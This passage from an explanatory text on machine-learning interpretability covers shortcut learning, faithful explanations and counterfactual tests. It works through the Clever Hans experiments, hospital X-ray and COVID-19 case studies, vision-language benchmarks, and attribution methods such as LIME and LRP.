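Random guessing would score 10%. The lowest of the three results is the most informative because the visible features in that training set consistently pointed to the wrong class, so the network could only have learned the right classes from patterns that people could not see.

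These patterns help on new photographs from the same source, so they are not accidents of the training set, but they are still spurious by the standard of human-likeness. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with patterns people do recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they appear. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that depend on predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

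Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and true to the model.

### Three things to explain

Someone who asks why a program reported sheep in a picture may want to know why it gave that output for that picture, what general rule it follows, or how training produced the rule. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

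Late in training, the two-weight model adds 4 points to the score for a clearly visible animal and 1.5 for grass, so a sheep in a field scores 5.5. Moving the sheep to a kitchen changes the grass contribution to −1.5 and lowers the score to 2.5, which still means "sheep". Removing the animal from the field gives −4 + 1.5 = −2.5, which means "no sheep". "Because of the animal" is therefore a fair explanation of the original output.

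It is a poor guide to the general rule, in which grass still adds to the score. If mist reduces the animal's contribution to 1 point, the sheep scores 2.5 in the field but −0.5 in a yard without grass, so the model misses it there.

Even a complete description of the rule would not show why the model learned it. The model might rely on grass because the training set had few exceptions, because someone had duplicated the typical photographs, or because the network had memorised the exceptions. The network's design may also be partly responsible, as with the stars and moons. A developer needs to know the cause, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

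### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, from whether it is plausible, meaning it convinces people. If a sheep detector relied on grass, "I saw a woolly coat and four legs" would be plausible but unfaithful. "The hillside is green" would be faithful, though it would sound like a poor reason to report sheep.

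An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can be worse than no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

They argue that people cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by judging how good it seems, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted text would have nothing to do with how the model decided. For similar reasons, a person's ability to predict the model's output from an explanation is only indirect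 evidence that the explanation is faithful.

A more direct test is to change the cue that an explanation names and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. An input with only that cue changed is called a counterfactual input. If a program reports sheep in an empty field "because of the grass", replacing the grass with sand should remove the report or at least lower the program's score for sheep. The score matters because a cue can contribute without deciding the output, as grass did for the clearly visible sheep.

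An explanation could pass this minimum test by naming one real cue while leaving out several others. Jacovi and Goldberg consider complete faithfulness unrealistic and recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

Failing the test can also be misleading. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that language models can give different answers to the same input across runs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. An edit that makes the text unnatural may also cause a refusal unrelated to the cue. Repeating runs and making harmless edits for comparison would show how much the output varies even when the cue is unchanged.

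### When either cue is enough

The test has a harder problem when either of two cues is enough to produce the answer. Suppose a detector reports sheep whenever an image contains a sheep or a green field. Given an image of a sheep in a green field, it still reports sheep if someone replaces only the grass or removes only the animal. Changing one cue at a time would suggest that neither matters, although removing both would change the answer.

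Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. Neither the grass nor the animal meets the second condition. Mueller argues that methods built on this account will systematically miss such causes inside neural networks too.

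Two common measures of faithfulness disagree about this case. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them, in slightly simplified notation, as:

- sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the named parts of x)
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named parts)

Here s is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the named parts alone preserve the answer, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them makes the answer less likely. Suppose s is 1 when at least one cue is present and 0 otherwise. An explanation that names only the grass then scores 0 on both measures, which is the best possible score for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness. An explanation that names both cues scores 0 on sufficiency and 1 on comprehensiveness,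 the best score on each.

Shanklin and colleagues also show that the two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that which measure to use depends on the claim in the explanation. For this detector, it is true that the grass was enough to produce the answer, but false that the answer would have been different without the grass.

Adding cues, as well as removing them, reveals the model's two routes to the answer. If we start from a picture of an empty room, the model answers "sheep" when we add only grass, and also when we add only the animal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar case inside a network, where two components copy the input and either can produce the output. Observing the network's ordinary behaviour cannot show which component is responsible, and the report should say that either would suffice. In this small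 example, setting each component separately to fixed values settles the question. In larger networks, a second route may exist only in some contexts, and finding a set of changes that would settle the question there is still an open problem.

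## Finding a shortcut by changing the input

Researchers can often find out what a model relies on by changing its input, even if they cannot look inside it. Psychologists used this method on animals long before machine learning. A famous case was Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, never charged admission, and in September 1904 a commission of 13 people concluded that no trick was involved. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that explained the horse's success.

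Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see, and alternated these trials with ones where the questioner had seen the card. Tiredness or unease should have made Hans fail at both. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Then they told each other their numbers and repeated the problem.

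Pfungst next varied whether Hans could see the questioner. The horse wore large blinders throughout, and the questioner stood either out of sight or a step further forward, in view. The discomfort of the blinders was therefore the same in both conditions.

| Task | Correct with the cue available | Correct with the cue withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number (questioner knew it or not) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
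| Finding a named word (questioner knew its place or not) | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers (questioner knew the sum or not) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a number (questioner in view or not) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

A test that only partly removes a cue can miss a shortcut, as earlier trials with smaller blinders showed. Hans kept trying to peer round the blinders, and in 39 of the 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those correctly, but only 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly had not seen the questioner. Anyone who counted both kinds of trial as "unseen", as von Osten did, would get a success rate of about 53% and might conclude that Hans did not need to see anyone.

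Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. Without knowing it, they bent forward slightly after asking a question and gave a slight upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. He ran 26 such tests, with similar results. The blinders had shown that Hans needed to see something, which these tests identified as the questioner's upward movement.

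Pfungst found evidence against von Osten's alternative explanation, that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind. Von Osten's own demonstrations had seemed to confirm it, since Hans failed when von Osten blocked the supposed sound. But when Pfungst repeated them, Hans gave some correct answers when he supposedly could not hear, and did just as well when Pfungst did not think of the question.

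### Ways to change an input

With a sheep detector, the simplest test is to add the suspected cue. A researcher takes pictures in which the model reports no sheep, adds grass to each one, and runs the model again. The flip rate is the share of pictures whose output changes to "sheep". For a cue c and a class k, it is

F(c, k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ + c) = k]

where the sum runs over the N inputs that the model did not originally assign to k. Here xᵢ + c is an input with the cue added, f gives the model's output, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If adding grass to 200 pictures makes the detector report sheep in 150 of them, the flip rate is 75%. Some of these flips may come from the editing itself, so the researcher should also add something irrelevant, such as sand. If sand flips 10 of the same pictures, or 5%, grass has an effect of about 70 percentage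 points beyond that of a similar edit. Some studies of explanations use a flip rate to confirm that a model really relies on a planted cue.

A flip rate misses any effect too small to change the model's answer, such as the effect of grass on the score for "sheep" when the sheep is clearly visible. Researchers can detect these effects by recording how much the model's score or probability changes for each picture.

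Swapping the background removes one cue and adds another. The researcher cuts a sheep out of a field and pastes it into a kitchen, then pastes it into a different field as a control. Both pictures have artificial edges from the pasting, so a difference in the model's output is more likely to come from the setting. Pasting a dog into the field tests for the opposite mistake, which is labeling the dog a sheep because it is in a field.

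Another test is to remove the part of the input that should determine the answer. If a model can still tell sheep photographs from others with every animal removed, the backgrounds must contain information about the label. If researchers train a separate model on the backgrounds alone and it succeeds, they know the cue is in the data, but they still have to test whether the original model uses it.

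Finally, researchers can collect inputs from another source, such as a different region or hospital. These inputs are natural, and researchers do not have to guess the cue beforehand. But a new source usually differs in many ways, so they cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which cue caused it.

### Familiar animals at new sites

The camera-trap experiment by Beery and colleagues, in which the error rate roughly doubled at new sites, was a test of this last kind. To keep other differences small, they split the pictures from familiar sites by day, using even-numbered days for training and odd-numbered days for testing. An earlier split of the pictures at a single date had mixed the effect of the site with seasonal changes in plants and animals.

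Training on more pictures from the same sites hardly improved accuracy at new sites. With pictures cropped to the animal, accuracy was 80.6% when the researchers trained on a quarter of the images from each site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. They estimated that the classifier needed about 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new sites as it did with 500 at familiar ones. The estimate is rough because their fitted lines matched the data only loosely.

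Finding an animal depended less on the site than naming it did. On a standard measure of detection that runs from 0 to 100, a program that drew a box around each animal scored about 77 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones. When the researchers let it use its most confident detection from each burst of pictures, it scored about 85 at both familiar and new sites. The photographs are still used to test recognition across regions. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna.

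### X-rays from other hospitals

Later in 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published a similar study in medicine, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

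A model trained on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 on those from Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither model did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana than on those from its own training site, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to detect a small drop.

A model trained on both the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a model could do well on the combined set by giving Mount Sinai images higher scores. The researchers calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

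The model could easily have learned this, because the hospital can be identified from the images. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have hidden the source.

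To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues trained a model on each of five sets of patients, varying the difference from set to set. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of its patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate in training data, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate in training data, NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
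|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the disease, the model did about equally well on held-out images from the same hospitals and on images from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on the held-out images and, in general, the worse it did on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because the training sets differed mainly in the strength of the suspected cue.

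### COVID-19 and the limits of outside data

During the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in the training data.

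DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, on 408 positive X-rays taken mostly from scientific publications and websites, and on the NIH's negative X-rays. On X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did poorly on X-rays from elsewhere, even though the positive and negative Spanish X-rays came from the same region.

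The researchers considered whether the drop came from the models' complexity or from how the images were chosen and labeled. Simpler models did no better on outside data. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because many of the published X-rays might have shown unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

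The markers for left and right looked different in the positive and negative sources, so the researchers then swapped these markers between pairs of X-rays. A marker typical of positive images raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19, and a marker typical of negative images lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the output significantly less. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image also raised the estimate, so the model probably used the patient's position too.

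Testing on outside data can miss a shortcut if the training data and the outside data contain the same cue. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both sets of data, a model can use it and still pass the outside test. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. Zech and colleagues had described a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital where treated patients are common, but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department.

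Later work looked for cues in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether networks that each detect one property of an image could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. A year into the pandemic, a review found a lack of X-ray models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for that lack.

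### Answering from half of a text

The best-known case of withholding part of the input comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "A man is sleeping" contradicts the hypothesis "Nobody is asleep". A model should not be able to choose the right label from the hypothesis alone, because the label also depends on the premise.

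Gururangan and colleagues reported in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a classifier could often choose the right label from the hypothesis alone. Paid workers had written the hypotheses to fit given labels, and their writing habits gave clues to those labels. For example, they often used negative words when writing contradictions.

To test whether a model given both sentences relies on such a cue, a researcher has to remove the cue from the hypothesis without changing how the hypothesis relates to the premise. "Nobody is asleep" could become "Everyone is awake", which still contradicts the premise but has no negative word. If the model becomes much less confident that the pair is a contradiction, it was probably using the negative word.

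### Vision-language models in 2026

Current vision-language models make related mistakes when a picture contradicts the norm. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2026), Vo and colleagues changed one element of something familiar, such as adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to a logo. The models tended to give the usual number of legs or stripes.

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change, removing one essential part of an object from a real photograph. The edited pictures include a bicycle without a handlebar and a kettle without a spout. The researchers asked nine models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They also asked the same question about the original photograph, to check that the model understood the question and could recognise the part. They used 452 pairs of pictures and queried the models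 in October 2026.

| Model | Correct when the part was missing | Correct on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 96.2% |
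| Human annotators | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The results on the edited pictures suggest that the models often inferred a part from the rest of the object instead of checking whether it was there. A test on the original pictures alone would have made all nine models seem reliable at checking. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same people's answers to decide which pictures to edit again. Several of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are not their developers' strongest, so the best systems may do better.

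The wording of the question does not seem to be the main cause. Luo and colleagues also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming the missing one. After they adjusted for parts the models left out even when present, the five models ranked in the same order as before.

The researchers also gave the models a simulated object detector report, which correctly listed the part as not found. When the report came before the question, average accuracy on the edited pictures rose from 50.6% to 57.7%. When it came after the model's first answer, with a request to reconsider, accuracy rose to 66.1%. Even then, the models left many of their initial mistakes uncorrected, from 43.5% for Kimi K2.5 to 84.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

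A model can also infer a whole object from its surroundings, as with the hillsides in Shane's pictures. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* sorted test images into four groups by whether an object and its usual context were each present. Accuracy on the worst group was 32.0% for LLaVA-1.6-7B (54.4% overall), 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (62.7% overall) and 47.5% for Qwen3.5-9B (59.8% overall).

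The same three models made far fewer mistakes on Causal-HalBench, a benchmark that compares original images with counterfactual ones. They reported absent objects at rates of 12.9%, 7.4% and 11.6%, compared with 56% to 65% for an unmodified model on the paper's own object-free images. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose and edit the pictures. All three models are small and open, so their scores are a poor guide to how the largest systems would perform.

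The text that accompanies a picture can also mislead a model. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that small open models kept a guess based on a sentence even when the picture contradicted it.

### Proposing cues automatically

In most of these tests, a person had to choose the cue. UNMASK, the method by Ravuru and Srivastava that found different cues in BERT and RoBERTa, instead uses language models to propose cues that a text classifier may rely on, then edit those cues out of the input.

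The method starts with a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels. A language model looks for surface patterns that recur in the examples but are not logically necessary for the task, and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for a negative word in the hypothesis. Other steps repair faulty code and remove duplicates.

The software then runs every check on the training data and keeps the patterns that are correlated with a label. It measures the correlation by an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the example of the thousand photographs, the odds of a sheep are 19 to 1 with grass and 1 to 19 without it, so the odds ratio is 361. For the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MNLI, the odds ratio is 2.86. To guard against coincidences, the software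 keeps a pattern only if the correlation appears in two separate parts of the data. It also drops patterns that appear in so many examples of a label that they may be part of the label's definition.

The next step checks whether the classifier seems to use the pattern. For a pattern linked to label k, it calculates

r = P(output = k | pattern present, true label ≠ k)

and compares this with the same rate when the pattern is absent. For the sheep detector, r would be how often the model reports sheep in pictures that have grass but no sheep. If r is not clearly higher with the pattern present, the method drops it.

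This comparison can still mislead, because texts that contain the pattern may share other features. UNMASK therefore makes counterfactual inputs. GPT-4o edits each text as little as possible to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit, the method measures

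Δp = p(k | edited text) − p(k | original text)

where p is the classifier's probability for the label. It counts the pattern as a cue that the classifier uses if the average of Δp is significantly negative and larger in size than a set threshold.

On MNLI, the method selected ten patterns, including negative words for "contradiction" and several kinds of word overlap between the sentences for "implies". The edits confirmed nine of the patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed for both classifiers, although its odds ratio was 10.01, much higher than that of "never".

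UNMASK also found ten patterns in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of them involved words for demographic groups. Together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, although UNMASK had no access to those annotations. A simpler method ranks single words by their correlation with the label, and its top ten were all insults.

The results on film reviews are harder to interpret. The method found words that predicted whether a review was positive, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the right outcome, because words of praise are central to the task. But an edit that removes "excellent" while keeping the review positive has to leave or add some other sign of praise, so the classifier's answer would hardly change even if it had relied on "excellent". As with the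 sheep in a green field, where either cue was enough, the result shows that the classifier did not need these particular words, but it may still have used them.

### Cues that nobody thought of, and edits that change too much

Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They discovered why only afterwards, by looking through the images. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the hospital stored the images from those scanners with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could have used the difference between the images as a shortcut. The researchers could not have edited out this difference before they noticed it.

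UNMASK widens the search, but only to patterns that a language model proposes and that can be written in one line of code. It would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one of its six parts, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. The researchers could not tell whether that part had no surface cues or only cues that the code could not express.

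Edits can also change more than the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that the original label still fit 94 of the edited texts. In the other six, the classifier could have been right to change its output. When a text contains several patterns, UNMASK removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

Editing a picture can leave traces that are hard to see. Luo and colleagues removed parts from photographs, using a generative image editor for 64% of the edited ones, and the editor often changed the resolution of the whole picture. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B could tell edited from original photographs with an AUC of about 0.9. The classifier may have been detecting the editing instead of the absence, in which case its success would not show that the model had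 registered the missing part without reporting it. When the researchers used only the activations for one region of the picture, a region far from the missing part worked as well (AUC 0.734) as the place where the part had been (AUC 0.727).

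## Finding a shortcut with heat maps

A researcher has to suspect a cue before editing it out of a picture. A heat map, also called a feature attribution, can suggest which cue to suspect. It scores each part of an input by how much that part contributed to the output, and software colours the picture by score. If the hillside scores high in a picture that a model labelled "sheep", the researcher knows to edit the hillside.

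### How the scores are calculated

The simplest heat maps use gradients. Training a model involves calculating how its error changes when each weight changes slightly. The same method can be used to calculate how the model's score f(x) changes when a pixel xᵢ changes slightly. A gradient map displays the size of that change, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, at every pixel.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, which can differ from how much the feature adds to the score. Late in training, the two-weight model multiplies grass, whose value is 1, by 1.5 and the faint animal feature, whose value is 0.2, by 20. Those weights are the gradients, so the animal's gradient is about 13 times as large as the grass's. But the animal adds 4 points to the score and grass adds 1.5, a ratio of less than 3.

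Gradients can also vanish when a model has more evidence than it needs. Take the detector that reports sheep if it finds either an animal or a green field, and write its score as

s = min(1, a + g)

where a is 1 if the animal is present, g is 1 if the grass is present, and each is otherwise 0. With both present, a slight reduction in either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero.

Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, avoids this problem by adding up the gradients on a path from a baseline b, often a black image, to the real input:

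IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

For the sheep in the field, a and g rise together from 0 to 1. The score climbs until both reach 0.5 and then stays at 1. Each gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each cue gets 0.5.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradients and works on any model that a researcher can query. For an image, it makes many copies with random patches greyed out and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula h that predicts the model's score from the patches that remain, by minimising

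Σ π(z) × (f(z) − h(z))²

Here z is a copy and f(z) is the model's score for it. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, at a rate set by the width σ, so the fit describes the model's behaviour near this picture. The weights in h are the heat map, and LIME limits their number to keep the result readable.

The either-cue detector has only four possible copies. If they all count equally, the best fit is h = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5g.

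| Animal | Grass | Detector's score | LIME's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 | 1.25 |
| present | removed | 1 | 0.75 |
| removed | present | 1 | 0.75 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0.25 |

LIME therefore gives each cue a weight of 0.5, as integrated gradients does, whereas removing one cue at a time suggests that neither matters. But LIME's result depends on σ. If each copy with one cue removed counts half as much as the original, and the copy with neither cue counts a tenth as much as the original, each cue's weight falls to 0.2.

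The fit is also inexact, because no linear formula can express "either is enough". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They add that greying out patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone is in every patch.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the method that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It starts with the output score and works backwards through the network, one layer at a time. In its basic form, it divides the relevance R of each unit j among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

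Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j. The conservation rule keeps the total score the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output: Σ Rₚ = f(x).

Suppose one hidden unit receives 3 from the animal and 1 from the grass, for an output of 4, and another receives 2 from the grass alone. The network adds the first output to half of the second and gets 5. Working backwards, LRP assigns 4 of the 5 to the first unit and splits it into 3 for the animal and 1 for the grass. It assigns the remaining 1 through the second unit to the grass. In total, the animal gets 3 and the grass gets 2.

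Conservation guarantees that the points add up to the right total, but not that they are divided correctly, so a map that gave all five points to an empty corner would also satisfy it. The basic formula becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by almost zero. To reduce this instability, a variant called LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, and another called LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

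### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Anyone could have found this pattern by counting, but only if they had thought to check that word.

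In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

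| Students' answers | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, although nearly half of the students had already suspected that the classifier was relying on the snow. The experiment had no reliable classifier for comparison, so it could not show whether similar maps would also make people distrust a good model.

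Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately. For the same photograph, LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector model. That corner contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse pictures.

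The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which made the Fisher vector model much less confident but barely changed the neural network's output. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so the researchers also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes heat maps for a whole class and clusters similar ones. For the Fisher vector model's horses, it found four patterns:

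- a horse and rider
- a tag in upright pictures
- a tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment

A person still has to look at each cluster and decide what it means.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

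### Tests on models with known faults

These successes do not show how often heat maps miss a shortcut or point to one that isn't there. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained such models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They linked one class to a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

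They checked each model's behaviour by adding the cue to pictures and measuring how often the model's prediction flipped to the class linked to that cue. They counted a model as faulty if this rate was above 85%, and as sound if it was below 10% for every cue and class.

The study covered four kinds of gradient-based heat map. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map for a faulty model, in which only the cue lights up. They scored the similarity with a standard visual index, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score close to 0. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for pictures with the tag.

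| Task | Maps of faulty models | Maps of sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the simplest gradient map was more similar to the ideal map of a fault for the sound models (0.76) than for the faulty ones (0.71). When a model relied on the blurred background, the maps largely missed it, with a similarity to the ideal map of only 0.13 to 0.35.

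Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One, called TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, they could not tell faulty models from sound ones by the results.

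The other method ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. When a model relied on the tag and the test picture had one, more of the top-ranked examples had tags too. To find the shortcut, a user would have to choose a tagged picture and notice the tags in the examples. The top-ranked examples also came from the correct class more often when the model was faulty, which could give a user false confidence.

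Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
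|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the group that had not been told, explanations lowered the rating of faulty models only to the middle of the scale. Even in the group that had been told, only people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty models. This effect is much weaker than the one in the husky study, where students saw two revealing mistakes and had to say how the classifier worked.

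### Signs that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion by replacing the human judge with software. The researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), using pictures of simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model behind it was faulty, and tested it on explanations from models not used in its training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

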